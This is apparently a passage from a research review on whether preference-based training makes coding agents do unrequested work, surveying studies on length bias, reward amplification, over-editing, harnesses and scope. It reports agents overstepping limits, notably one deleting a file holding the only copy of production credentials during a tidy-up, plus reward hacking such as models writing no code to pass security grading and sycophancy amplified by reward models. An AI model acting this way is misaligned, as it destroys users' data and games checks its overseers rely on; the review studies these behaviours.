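Mokhova and colleagues also asked models which kind of code they would choose, first from a description and then from the code itself. GPT-5 mini chose the code that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model judge's stated preference about heavily commented code is therefore a poor predictor of what it will reward.

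*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used choices that developers made while working on their own problems. It has about 500 comparisons each for code completion, coding questions in a chat, and edits to existing code. The developers had written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, unlike raters hired to judge someone else's prompt.

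The researchers listed qualities for each setting and had GPT-5.1 decide which of the two outputs had more of each. They then estimated how strongly each quality influenced the developers and 13 model judges. In chat, the judges gave more weight than developers to detailed explanations of the code. For GPT-5 the gap was 0.355 on a logarithmic scale, so a fuller explanation improved an answer's odds of being preferred about 1.4 times as much with GPT-5 as with developers. Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations and developers prefer shorter ones.

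For edits, by contrast, developers gave more weight than the judges did to clear, explicit code, including helpful comments and descriptive names. Mittal and colleagues think the judges mainly checked whether an output made the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers saw an edit as a chance to improve the code. If so, some developers may welcome the renamed variables in the validation patch. But the comments and names may have been part of the new code the developer requested. Also, of the three judges that individually showed a clear gap with developers on this quality, one gave it more weight than developers did.

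Two of the qualities for chat are closely related to scope. One is whether the answer makes only the requested change, and its example of a poor answer begins by announcing a full redesign. The other is whether the answer keeps to the user's goals, and its example of a poor answer rewrites the whole system when the user wanted a change to the login code. No judge differed detectably from developers on either quality. Judges and developers may penalise such answers equally, neither may penalise them, or 500 comparisons may be too few to reveal a difference.

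Small gaps would be hard to detect in data this noisy. Even the best judges predicted developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. People did better, but their majority vote matched the original developer's choice on only two-thirds of a sample of 30 edits.

### Preferences for work beyond the request

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on assistants that search the web and found that users favoured answers with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209), although citing Wikipedia counted slightly against an answer (−0.071). The first coefficient covers all citations, whether or not the cited page supports the claim, so it doesn't show whether users value evidence or are impressed by the number of links. Someone who uses a search tool also plausibly expects sources, so citations are within the scope of most such requests.

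*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models give help beyond what the user asked for. In one part of the study, eight raters compared ordinary responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro with responses it wrote when given the benchmark's marking criteria. Excluding ties, they chose the guided response in about 80% of 144 comparisons. They still chose it 70.3% of the time when the ordinary response had met the criteria.

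This result is the most direct sign that people may like proactive help, but the two responses could differ in many ways besides how much they offered. Some of the ordinary responses hedged or fell short, so part of the gain came from fixing weak answers. The criteria also describe help that the benchmark's designers thought worth giving. An assistant that rewrites a class unasked has no such criteria to follow, so the result is weak evidence about extras of uncertain value.

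People can at least recognise when a response goes beyond the request. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two raters judged 98 items on whether the response met a need the task never stated. They agreed on 87.8% of items, which corresponds to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper has no comparable human standard for which response was better, and two people are too few to represent raters in general.

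Raters in these studies never chose between a result that stays within the request and the same result with an unrequested deliverable added. A search for a study with that comparison found none. This is the main gap in the case that helpfulness training produces gold-plating, because the second of its four claims depends on that comparison. The findings on length can't fill the gap, because a person who dislikes a padded paragraph might still be glad of an extra test, and a reward model that scores long explanations highly might score a sprawling patch lower.

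The materials for such a study already exist. In their work on over-editing, Goel and colleagues identified blocks of changes that could be removed from a successful patch without making it fail its tests. A patch with and without one of these blocks would make a matched pair, once someone had checked that the user hadn't wanted the block for other reasons.

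## Does training on preferences make an assistant do more than it was asked?

Preference-based training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in how an assistant behaves. Researchers have measured this repeatedly for answer length and a few times for format. There is much less evidence on unrequested work, and in the main study, researchers trained the tendency into the model directly instead of asking raters what they preferred.

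### How a slight preference grows

In the last step of training, the algorithm searches for the assistant with the highest average score, after a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The number β sets the size of the penalty. A large β holds the assistant close to where it started, and a small β leaves it freer to change. The problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, credit to papers from 2007 and 2023:

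π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing output y, r(y) is the score of y, and π(y) is the probability of y after training. The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose raters compare a bare fix with the same fix plus some padding, and choose the padded version 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives an exponent of about 2.0, so training multiplies the odds of padding by about 7.4. If the starting model padded 30% of its outputs, the odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, to about 3.2, so the trained model pads about 76% of its outputs.

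Padding spreads this far because training rewards even a small gain in score. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring assistant would pad every time. The 45% of votes for the bare fix narrow the score gap, but the procedure doesn't make the assistant leave 45% of its fixes bare.

If raters choose the padded version only 45% of the time, the gap has the same size but the opposite sign, and the same mechanism reduces padding. The table shows both cases for a model that initially pads 30% of its outputs.

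| β | Padded outputs after training, if raters choose padding 55% of the time | Padded outputs after training, if raters choose padding 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1% |

A preference of this size is realistic. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the chosen answer was longer in 55.25% of the pairs in a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. That figure counts any difference in length, whatever the reason for the choice, so it doesn't measure a preference for padding.

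The example also makes several assumptions that real training doesn't meet. It assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, that the two outputs differ only in padding, and that the preference is equally strong on every task. It also assumes that training reaches the exact solution, but developers often stop sooner, and a real model may be unable to represent that solution.

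### When a behaviour spreads without being preferred

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same formula but drops the assumption that outputs are otherwise alike. It proves that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when outputs that show it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) under the starting model than outputs that don't. If training is weak, it is enough to compare average scores. Extras could therefore become more common even if raters were indifferent to them, as long as the starting model tended to add them to its better fixes.

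The size of the change also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to the share of that model's outputs that show the behaviour multiplied by the share that don't. If the starting model never rewrites a class that nobody mentioned, training has nothing to amplify, at least in this idealised setting. Strong training can also favour a behaviour whose outputs score lower on average, because a few extremely high scores can outweigh the lower average.

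Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about direction on sycophancy. For factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they had reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. This selection favors high-scoring responses, as training does, but it doesn't change the model itself.

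### Tests with a planted preference

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran a cleaner test of amplification, because they created the preference themselves. They took pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed each answer with a first name. Sixty simulated raters voted on the pairs. On average, the raters had a bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards names that suggested a particular gender, and a separate bias of about the same size for race. With a bias of 1.0, an answer with the favoured name would beat an equally good answer about 73% of the time.

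The starting models used each group of names about equally often. After direct preference optimisation, a model with half a billion parameters chose the favoured gender 96% of the time and the favoured race 99% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 97% and 99%. The bias multiplied a typical rater's odds of choosing the favoured gender by about 2.7, while training multiplied the smaller model's odds by about 27. When Ferrara and colleagues changed the training method to treat the bias as a property of the raters, 81% to 95% of the shift disappeared, so the raters' bias almost certainly caused it.

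They also trained the same models on real judgements from 227 people. In these data, answers at least 1.5 times as long as their rivals had a log-odds advantage of 0.99, and answers with markdown formatting had one of 0.98. Training lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger model's from 310 to 378. But the share of answers with markdown rose only from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, both within the margin of error.

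If the formula applied to each feature separately, both should have grown by similar amounts. One possible explanation is that the raters didn't judge matched pairs, so some of markdown's advantage may have come from other qualities of the formatted answers.

### Growth in length before 2025

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences and compared the length of the models' outputs before and after training. They repeated the training with β three times as large.

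| Preference data | How often the longer answer was preferred | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens after, with β tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people's ratings of answers to open questions) | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD (artificially generated preferences about dialogue) | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 97 |

Length grew most where the preference for it was weakest, partly because outputs for the technical questions were already close to the maximum length. The reward model seems to explain more of this pattern. On WebGPT, it agreed with raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among outputs for the same prompt. It had learned the preference for length, which is an easy pattern, far better than whatever else the raters cared about. Some of the amplification therefore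 happened when the reward model was trained, before the assistant's own training began. The worked example leaves out this step.

Almost all of the assistant's improvement on WebGPT came from length. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained. A larger β nearly stopped the growth in length on WebGPT but made little difference on the other two datasets.

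Changing the preference data could reverse the growth in length. For the technical questions, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The model trained on the remaining pairs wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and model judges rated its outputs better than the standard version's 57% of the time. The same change had less effect on the dialogue data, where outputs still grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

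*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that often answered in lists after training, although the preference data didn't favour them. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists, but after training, about half of the assistant's answers were. In a summarisation task, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training doubled the length. However, when the researchers trained a model to keep its summaries consistent with the source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

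Combining five reward models didn't prevent any of this, because all five made the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later explained mathematically why averaging more reward models cancels out their independent errors but leaves the errors they share.

Lists became more common even though raters showed no visible preference for them, while Ferrara and colleagues found a clear preference for markdown that hardly changed the model. How often raters choose a feature is therefore a poor guide to what training will do. The same is likely true of unrequested work.

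### Recent models before and after the preference stage

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) report figures for each stage of training at T-Tech, which built a single model to serve more than 200 internal applications. They tried different methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on a Russian benchmark of difficult prompts, where the score is the percentage of comparisons the model won against a fixed rival.

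| Training | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.43 | 1,116 |
| Demonstrations | 74.92 | 1,388 |
| Demonstrations, then direct preference optimisation | 85.13 | 2,064 |
| The same, with more pairs in which the shorter answer won | 85.56 | 2,010 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a larger β | 86.02 | 1,220 |

Direct preference optimisation made answers about 49% longer, and adding more examples in which the shorter answer was preferred barely reduced the increase. On the company's own requests, the average answer grew from 308 to 384 tokens. The longer answers scored better, but the last version scored slightly higher still with about 40% fewer tokens, which suggests that most of the added length was unnecessary.

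Tsymboi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with only the reward model's score. Because that score favoured long answers, the resulting model made up further questions and answered those too. This shows that training can produce unrequested work. The researchers don't say how often it happened, and they fixed the problem before deployment, so the result doesn't show that finished assistants do the same.

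*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, also found that outputs became significantly longer after the preference stage. In many of the preference pairs, nobody had compared the two answers. The developers took the winner from a large model and the loser from a small one, assuming the large model would usually be better, but the large model also wrote more. For other pairs, they used a model judge that tended to favour longer answers. When they limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens in conversational data, outputs became substantially shorter. Their informal tests almost always favoured the shorter version, even though it did worse on some mathematics benchmarks.

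Lambert instead attributes the growth in length to average users, who often like longer, complete answers, and to training that matches the average preference of many raters. That may be true of some datasets, but people in the matched-pair tests mostly chose shorter answers, and the Olmo data had a length bias that didn't depend on users. Pairs made from a large and a small model can also have a bias toward shorter answers. In two such datasets that *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* examined, the larger model's answer was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs.

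Some of the growth also comes from other training stages. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) measured the length of a model's answers to 50 school mathematics questions. The answers averaged 289 characters before any of this training, 426 after 1,000 demonstrations, and 446 after a further 9,000 preference examples. Most of the increase came from the demonstrations, so someone who compared only the original model with the finished assistant would be wrong to attribute all of it to preferences. When the same model was trained on preferences without demonstrations first, its answers reached 568 characters and often rambled.

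### A model taught to avoid saying too little

*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test of whether an assistant ignores the limits of a request, which length before and after training can't show. Han trained three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same 240 Chinese-language tasks, all variations on 12 basic cases. Each version was trained with different example responses and system prompts. One learned to answer proportionately, another to avoid saying too little by adding context or related help, and the third to give the minimum that would do.

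Han then gave each version 50 new prompts with an instruction that limited the answer. Lengths are in Chinese characters.

| Instruction | Taught to answer proportionately | Taught to avoid saying too little | Taught to say the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative but don't ramble | 23 | 34 | 29 |
| Stay within the request | 22 | 40 | 27 |
| Don't add help that nobody asked for | 24 | 29 | 27 |

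When both versions were told to stay within the request, the second wrote nearly twice as much as the first, a gap of 18 characters (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). When they were told not to add unrequested help, the instruction most relevant to gold-plating, the gap was only about 5 characters, which could be due to chance. An explicit ban may work better than a general request to stay in scope, but with 50 short answers the difference is uncertain.

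Wordiness doesn't fully explain the extra characters. Han gave the models an answer that was already sufficient and let them continue. The second version stopped at once in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the first and 63 for the third. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the second version stopped at once in only 3 cases, compared with 49 for the first and 71 for the third. The second version of a small English-language model also wrote the most. It did so again when Han trained all three versions with the same system prompt, so differences between the prompts can't explain the whole effect.

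A later preference stage could reverse the tendency. When Han trained the second version on pairs in which short answers were preferred, its responses to the stay-in-scope instruction fell from 40 characters to 13. The same training cut the English-language model's average from 226 characters to 165, still above the 138 of the version taught to answer proportionately. Preference training in the opposite direction lengthened the first version's responses from 22 characters to 47. Han tested each of these later versions on only 12 cases per instruction, and calls the evidence for the lengthening effect weaker, partly because longer training didn't strengthen that effect.

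Han's study shows that a tendency to do too much can persist after a user has asked for less, and that preference training can strengthen or weaken it. It doesn't show that raters' choices create the tendency. The second version learned from responses written to be expansive, which no rater had chosen over alternatives. In the later stages, the experiment's design determined the direction of the preference. The expansive examples were also usually longer than the others, so the model may partly have learned just to write more. Connecting the result to ordinary helpfulness training would require evidence that real raters choose the expansive answers.

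### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to count unrequested work before and after a preference stage. A first attempt would take fairly little work, because the Olmo developers released their models at several stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including one after demonstrations, one after direct preference optimisation and one after reinforcement learning. Researchers could give these three the same narrow programming tasks and count the unrequested changes. A rise after direct preference optimisation would be useful evidence, but researchers still wouldn't know whether a preference for extras had caused it. The limit on length in the Olmo data might also hide an effect that occurs in other assistants.

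A decisive experiment would vary the preference. Raters would choose between matched patches, one with an unrequested addition and one without, and wouldn't know the purpose of the study. The researchers would then train several copies of one model on these pairs and a large set of ordinary comparisons, changing only which patch in each pair is marked as preferred.

| Copy of the model | Winner in each matched pair | Expected result if raters like extras and training amplifies this |
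|---|---|---|
| Real choices | The patch that raters chose | Most unrequested work |
| Random choices | Decided by a coin toss | Less than with real choices |
| Reversed choices | The patch that raters rejected | Least unrequested work |

The copy with random choices is the essential control. If its unrequested work also rose well above the starting model's, the ordinary comparisons or the training procedure would have caused that part of the increase. If raters disliked extras, the three copies should rank in the opposite order. If all three did equal amounts of unrequested work, the raters' preference about extras would have had no detectable effect.

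The researchers should also train each copy with more than one value of β. According to the formula, halving β squares the factor by which the odds change, so a factor of 3 would become 9. Real training may not follow the formula exactly, but if a preference causes the extra work, its effect should be larger when β is lower, because the penalty is weaker.

A reviewer who doesn't know which copy wrote each patch would check its changes against a list of requirements written in advance. The researchers would need about 700 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of patches with unrequested work. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can produce different models. Half the tasks could include an instruction to stay in scope, as in Han's study, to test whether users can easily turn the behaviour off.

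An experiment would need to measure length, correctness and tone separately, because changing one preference can affect other behaviour. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in a small model, its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A coding assistant that stopped rewriting classes might similarly start skipping necessary tests.

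None of this requires a large laboratory. Ferrara and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics processor, and a researcher could replace their planted signatures with planted extras in code. Most of the cost would be paying experienced programmers to compare the pairs and check the patches.

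## What else could cause the extra work?

Raters' preferences are only one possible reason an agent might fix the validation rule and also rewrite a class that nobody mentioned. The agent may have picked up the habit from careful code in its training data, or from training that scored it only on passing tests. The request may have been vague, or the harness may have encouraged the agent to keep going. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things, and researchers have tested some of the predictions, mostly on code.

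### Imitation of thorough code and writing

Published code in a model's training text often checks its inputs, handles errors and comes with documentation and tests, because strangers will rely on it. A model that reproduces this style when someone wants a one-line fix will add things the request doesn't cover, even if no rater preferred them. Demonstrations can have the same effect. In the study of school mathematics answers described earlier, they accounted for most of the growth in length.

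Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, show how readily a model learns the size of its edits from examples. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest correct fix, and measured how far a repair went beyond it:

Excess = d(repaired program, buggy program) − d(original program, buggy program)

Here d is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer program. An excess of 0.2 means the repair changed about 20% more of the function than it had to. Three developers compared pairs of working repairs. In about 95% of the pairs they could decide on, they found the repair with less excess easier to review.

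In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of minimal repairs. It then fixed 93% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of those with unfamiliar kinds. Its successful repairs were about as small as the reference fixes in both cases, so it had learned to make small edits better than it had learned to repair code. Bulky examples would presumably teach bulky edits in the same way, but the researchers didn't test that. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a related case in which repeated security improvements produced over-engineered training examples, and models trained on them wrote less useful code. This is only indirect support, because less useful code isn't necessarily longer.

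If agents imitate developers, they should leave about as much unneeded code as developers do. Goel and colleagues applied their removal test to both. On the 500 Python tasks, 88.7% of the blocks of code in an average agent patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in an average developer patch. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. A further check on the Python tasks also counted a block as needed if it made the program behave like the developer's version. Developers scored higher on this check, with 97.0% against 92.5% for agents, but it favours them because their own patches set the standard. Agents therefore seem fairly similar to developers in this respect. Imitation would explain this, but so would preference-based training that happened to raise the amount of unneeded code from a lower starting level.

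In the simplest form of imitation, a model might write out a published solution it remembers instead of repairing the user's version. To test this, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reworded the correct solutions before putting bugs into them. The share of edits that were necessary for the repair rose only from 73% to about 76%, so memorised solutions explain little of the rewriting. Rewording would not remove a general habit of writing thorough code, which could still explain the rest.

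Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from training demonstrations. A developer who did this without changing the preference stage would also test the imitation explanation, because a fall in extra work would mean the demonstrations had contributed to it.

### Training on tests

A patch that passes its tests typically gets full reward whatever its size, so training on tests doesn't discourage extra code. It may even encourage some, because hidden tests can include unusual inputs that a patch with extra checks handles and a minimal fix does not. If the minimal fix passes 70% of the time and the patch with extra checks passes 75%, training on tests alone favours the patch with extra checks.

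A charge for extra edits can reverse this. Zhu and colleagues gave a failed repair −0.2 and a successful one 0.1 minus its excess. If the bare fix has no excess and the defensive version has an excess of 0.2, their average rewards are:

Bare fix = 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × (−0.2) = 0.01

Defensive version = 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.125

The 4-billion-parameter model's average excess on unfamiliar bugs was 0.050 when they trained it with this reward and 0.189 when they rewarded only correctness. The model trained only on correctness also solved slightly fewer problems (73.5% against 78.2%). Training on tests alone evidently leaves a lot of unnecessary editing.

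It is less clear that such training creates the excess. In another version of the experiment, where every program had exactly one bug, the model had an excess of 0.089 before any of this training. That is less than half of 0.189, but the tasks were different. The model trained with the edit charge also had a smaller excess on these tasks (0.024 instead of 0.050), so the tasks may explain some or all of the gap.

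The extra code is often the kind that training on tests might encourage. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a bug needed a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among the 530 successful repairs with the largest excess, which came from five leading models, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks. But a model that imitates production code would add them too, so they aren't enough to identify the cause.

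On the 500 Python tasks, 61% of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found were to tests and 13% were to documentation. Training on tests might encourage an agent to write its own tests, since they can help it find a correct fix. But it gives no obvious reward for documentation, because a missing explanation doesn't make a test fail. Imitation or raters' preferences would explain the extra documentation better.

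If training on tests were the main cause, models that solve more tasks might also leave more unneeded code. On DeepSWE, they tended to, with a correlation of 0.59 across 17 models. On the Python tasks, the two were almost unrelated. Even the DeepSWE result is weak evidence about training, because the models differ in many other ways.

Automated training can lengthen outputs even when nobody prefers long answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, that makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. GRPO averages the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so each token in a longer answer receives a smaller penalty. Other automated rewards can shorten outputs. For example, models graded pass or fail on security can learn to write no code, which always passes.

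### Requests that leave scope open

An agent with a vague instruction has to guess how much work the user wants, and may overestimate it. Zhu and colleagues' standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably interpret "complete" as a request for additions. When they also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a decrease in every setting. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a similar effect. Without an instruction to make minimal edits, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's edits that were necessary dropped by 40 percentage points.

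Unclear requests can't be the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the excess remained after the extra instruction. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of problems when told to make minimal edits, but only about 40% of its edits were necessary. Models also interpret the same vague request very differently. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models an identical buggy function, and among those that fixed it every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60. Something in the models, presumably their training, affects how much they add when a request is vague.

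Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied the actions agents take rather than the size of their edits. They built 500 scenarios in which an agent could complete a harmless request without exceeding its scope, and collected about 7,500 runs from four products and six models. A program counted a run as overeager if it found at least one action that the researchers had defined in advance as out of scope. To illustrate the problem, they describe a similar scenario in which a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

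Deleting the credentials goes beyond the request, but it isn't gold-plating, because the agent adds nothing to what the user asked for. Of the benchmark's 24 categories, "scope creep" sounds closest to gold-plating. In one replication, the rate in that category was 9.3% for Codex CLI and zero for the other three products. The overall rates are therefore better evidence of how well agents respect limits than of how often they add unwanted features.

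Qu and colleagues tested the effect of unclear requests by running 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text that stated what the user had consented to. Everything else stayed the same.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope statement | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

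The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the clarity of the scope varied along with four other features, such as the style of the prompt. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs when nothing indicated the scope and in 11.8% when the scenario stated what was out of bounds. That 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 paired scenarios by hand and treat the larger effect they found there as an upper bound. The paired results were also unstable. When they repeated the MiniMax-M2.7 runs without the scope statement, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

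### The harness

Qu and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses. They ran three models in all four products on the main set of scenarios.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

They describe the first three harnesses as permissive and OpenHands as one that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Its training was the same in both, so training can't be the whole cause. Agents in OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than in any other harness, so its low rates didn't come from doing less of the requested work.

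The reason for the gap is uncertain. Qu and colleagues turned off the prompts for users to approve actions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands, so users' refusals can't explain it. The cause might be the harnesses' built-in instructions or how they handle an agent's questions, but the researchers didn't vary these separately. People who checked 50 runs rejected six of the 25 that the program had flagged, so the rates are probably a little high.

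The model still mattered within a harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often of the three models in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI, so a model's tendency to overstep seems to depend on the harness.

For unneeded code, by contrast, Goel and colleagues found that the harness hardly mattered. They compared patches for Python tasks that the same models had solved in two harnesses. Passing the tests required 92.6% of the code blocks written in Claude Code and 92.3% of those written in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Differences between models in a single harness were much larger. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34, although they solved almost the same share of tasks.

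Goel and colleagues also checked whether the unneeded code was left over from debugging, which would mean a harness could clean it up. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks (about 4%) came from steps where the agent was exploring or testing an idea, while 83% came from steps where it was writing what it presented as the fix.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Qu and colleagues. A harness may strongly affect whether an agent deletes a file but have less influence on the code it writes for a fix. Goel and colleagues also examined only successful patches and didn't include OpenHands.

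A harness can add work more directly if it includes extra steps. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the main agent's plan or code and another copy criticise the review. This raised the success rate on the 500 Python tasks from 71.6% to 75.2%, but it sometimes enlarged the job. One task was to add a `header_rows` option to the code that writes tables in a particular text format in Astropy, an astronomy library. Working alone, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the run with review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was out of scope. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed.

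Qiu and Gill consider the added method unnecessary and blame the failure on scope creep. But Astropy's own code for this format now has a `read()` method that handles header rows, so the agent may have had a sensible idea and implemented it badly. The extra work began with the reviewer's question, not the user's request. The same model did the task both times, although a single pair of runs could also differ by chance. The review step had the opposite effect in another task, where the agent working alone wrote a 45-line patch that treated a symptom and failed, while the reviewed agent fixed the underlying bug in about 20 lines.

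### Predictions that separate the causes

Preference-based training remains a plausible cause alongside these. In the version of their experiment with one bug per program, Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of working repairs, with the smaller edit marked as preferred. Its excess fell from 0.089 to 0.013, although it solved fewer problems (64.0%, down from 74.5%). Training on preferences can therefore change how much unnecessary code a model writes, and a preference for larger edits would presumably increase it. But the researchers chose which repair was preferred, so the result doesn't show how training on ordinary raters' choices would affect the amount of unnecessary code.

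The causes can also reinforce one another. A vague request leaves an agent to decide how much to do, and its training and harness affect that decision. Evidence for one cause is therefore not evidence against the others.

| Possible cause | Prediction that would set it apart | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based training | Extra work changes during the preference stage, in the direction that raters favoured | Length and format can change this way, and chosen preferences can shrink edits; no published study appears to count unrequested work before and after the stage |
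| Imitation | Extra work appears before the preference stage and changes with the examples used in training | Training on minimal repairs produces small edits; agents and developers leave similar amounts of unneeded code |
| Training on tests | Extra code grows during this stage, mainly where it could affect a test, and shrinks when edits carry a cost | Excess was 0.189 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.050 with a charge for edits; no matching measurement from before training |
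| Unclear requests | A precise request removes the extra work, and different models then behave alike | One added instruction cut excess by about a third; large differences between models remained |
| Harness | The same model does more or less extra work when only the harness changes | Out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% for one model; the share of unneeded code hardly changed |

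## When is unrequested work worth having?

Some unrequested work helps the user. Suppose customers complain that a shop's website rejects their postcodes, and a user asks an agent to correct the validation rule. The checkout page has a second copy of the rule. If the agent corrects only the first copy, it has done what the user asked, but the customers still can't pay. The user couldn't have asked for the second correction because they have never seen that copy and don't know the program as well as the agent does.

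### The case for initiative

People leave details out of requests because they consider them obvious, haven't decided on them or don't know about them. Clients pay experts partly to fill these gaps. An accountant who files a tax return exactly as instructed without mentioning a deduction the client missed has done the job badly.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this argument. Anthropic wants its models to consider a user's final goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request, and holds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. There is also some evidence that gaps in requests do harm. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, agents completed less of the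 work when the goal was unclear.

The best evidence that extras can be valuable is about tests. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched, then ran the tests that the agents had added. These caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. The benchmark's own tests caught more (77.1%), but the agents' tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

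A user still has to decide whether to trust the new tests. Wang and colleagues argue that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests aren't independent evidence, and users have to check that the tests match what they wanted. In Goel and colleagues' study, agents wrote most of the tests after the fix and seldom showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. Without that before-and-after check, a test may just confirm the agent's misunderstanding.

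### What extras cost the recipient

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI patches and decide whether they would merge them, meaning add them to the project. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

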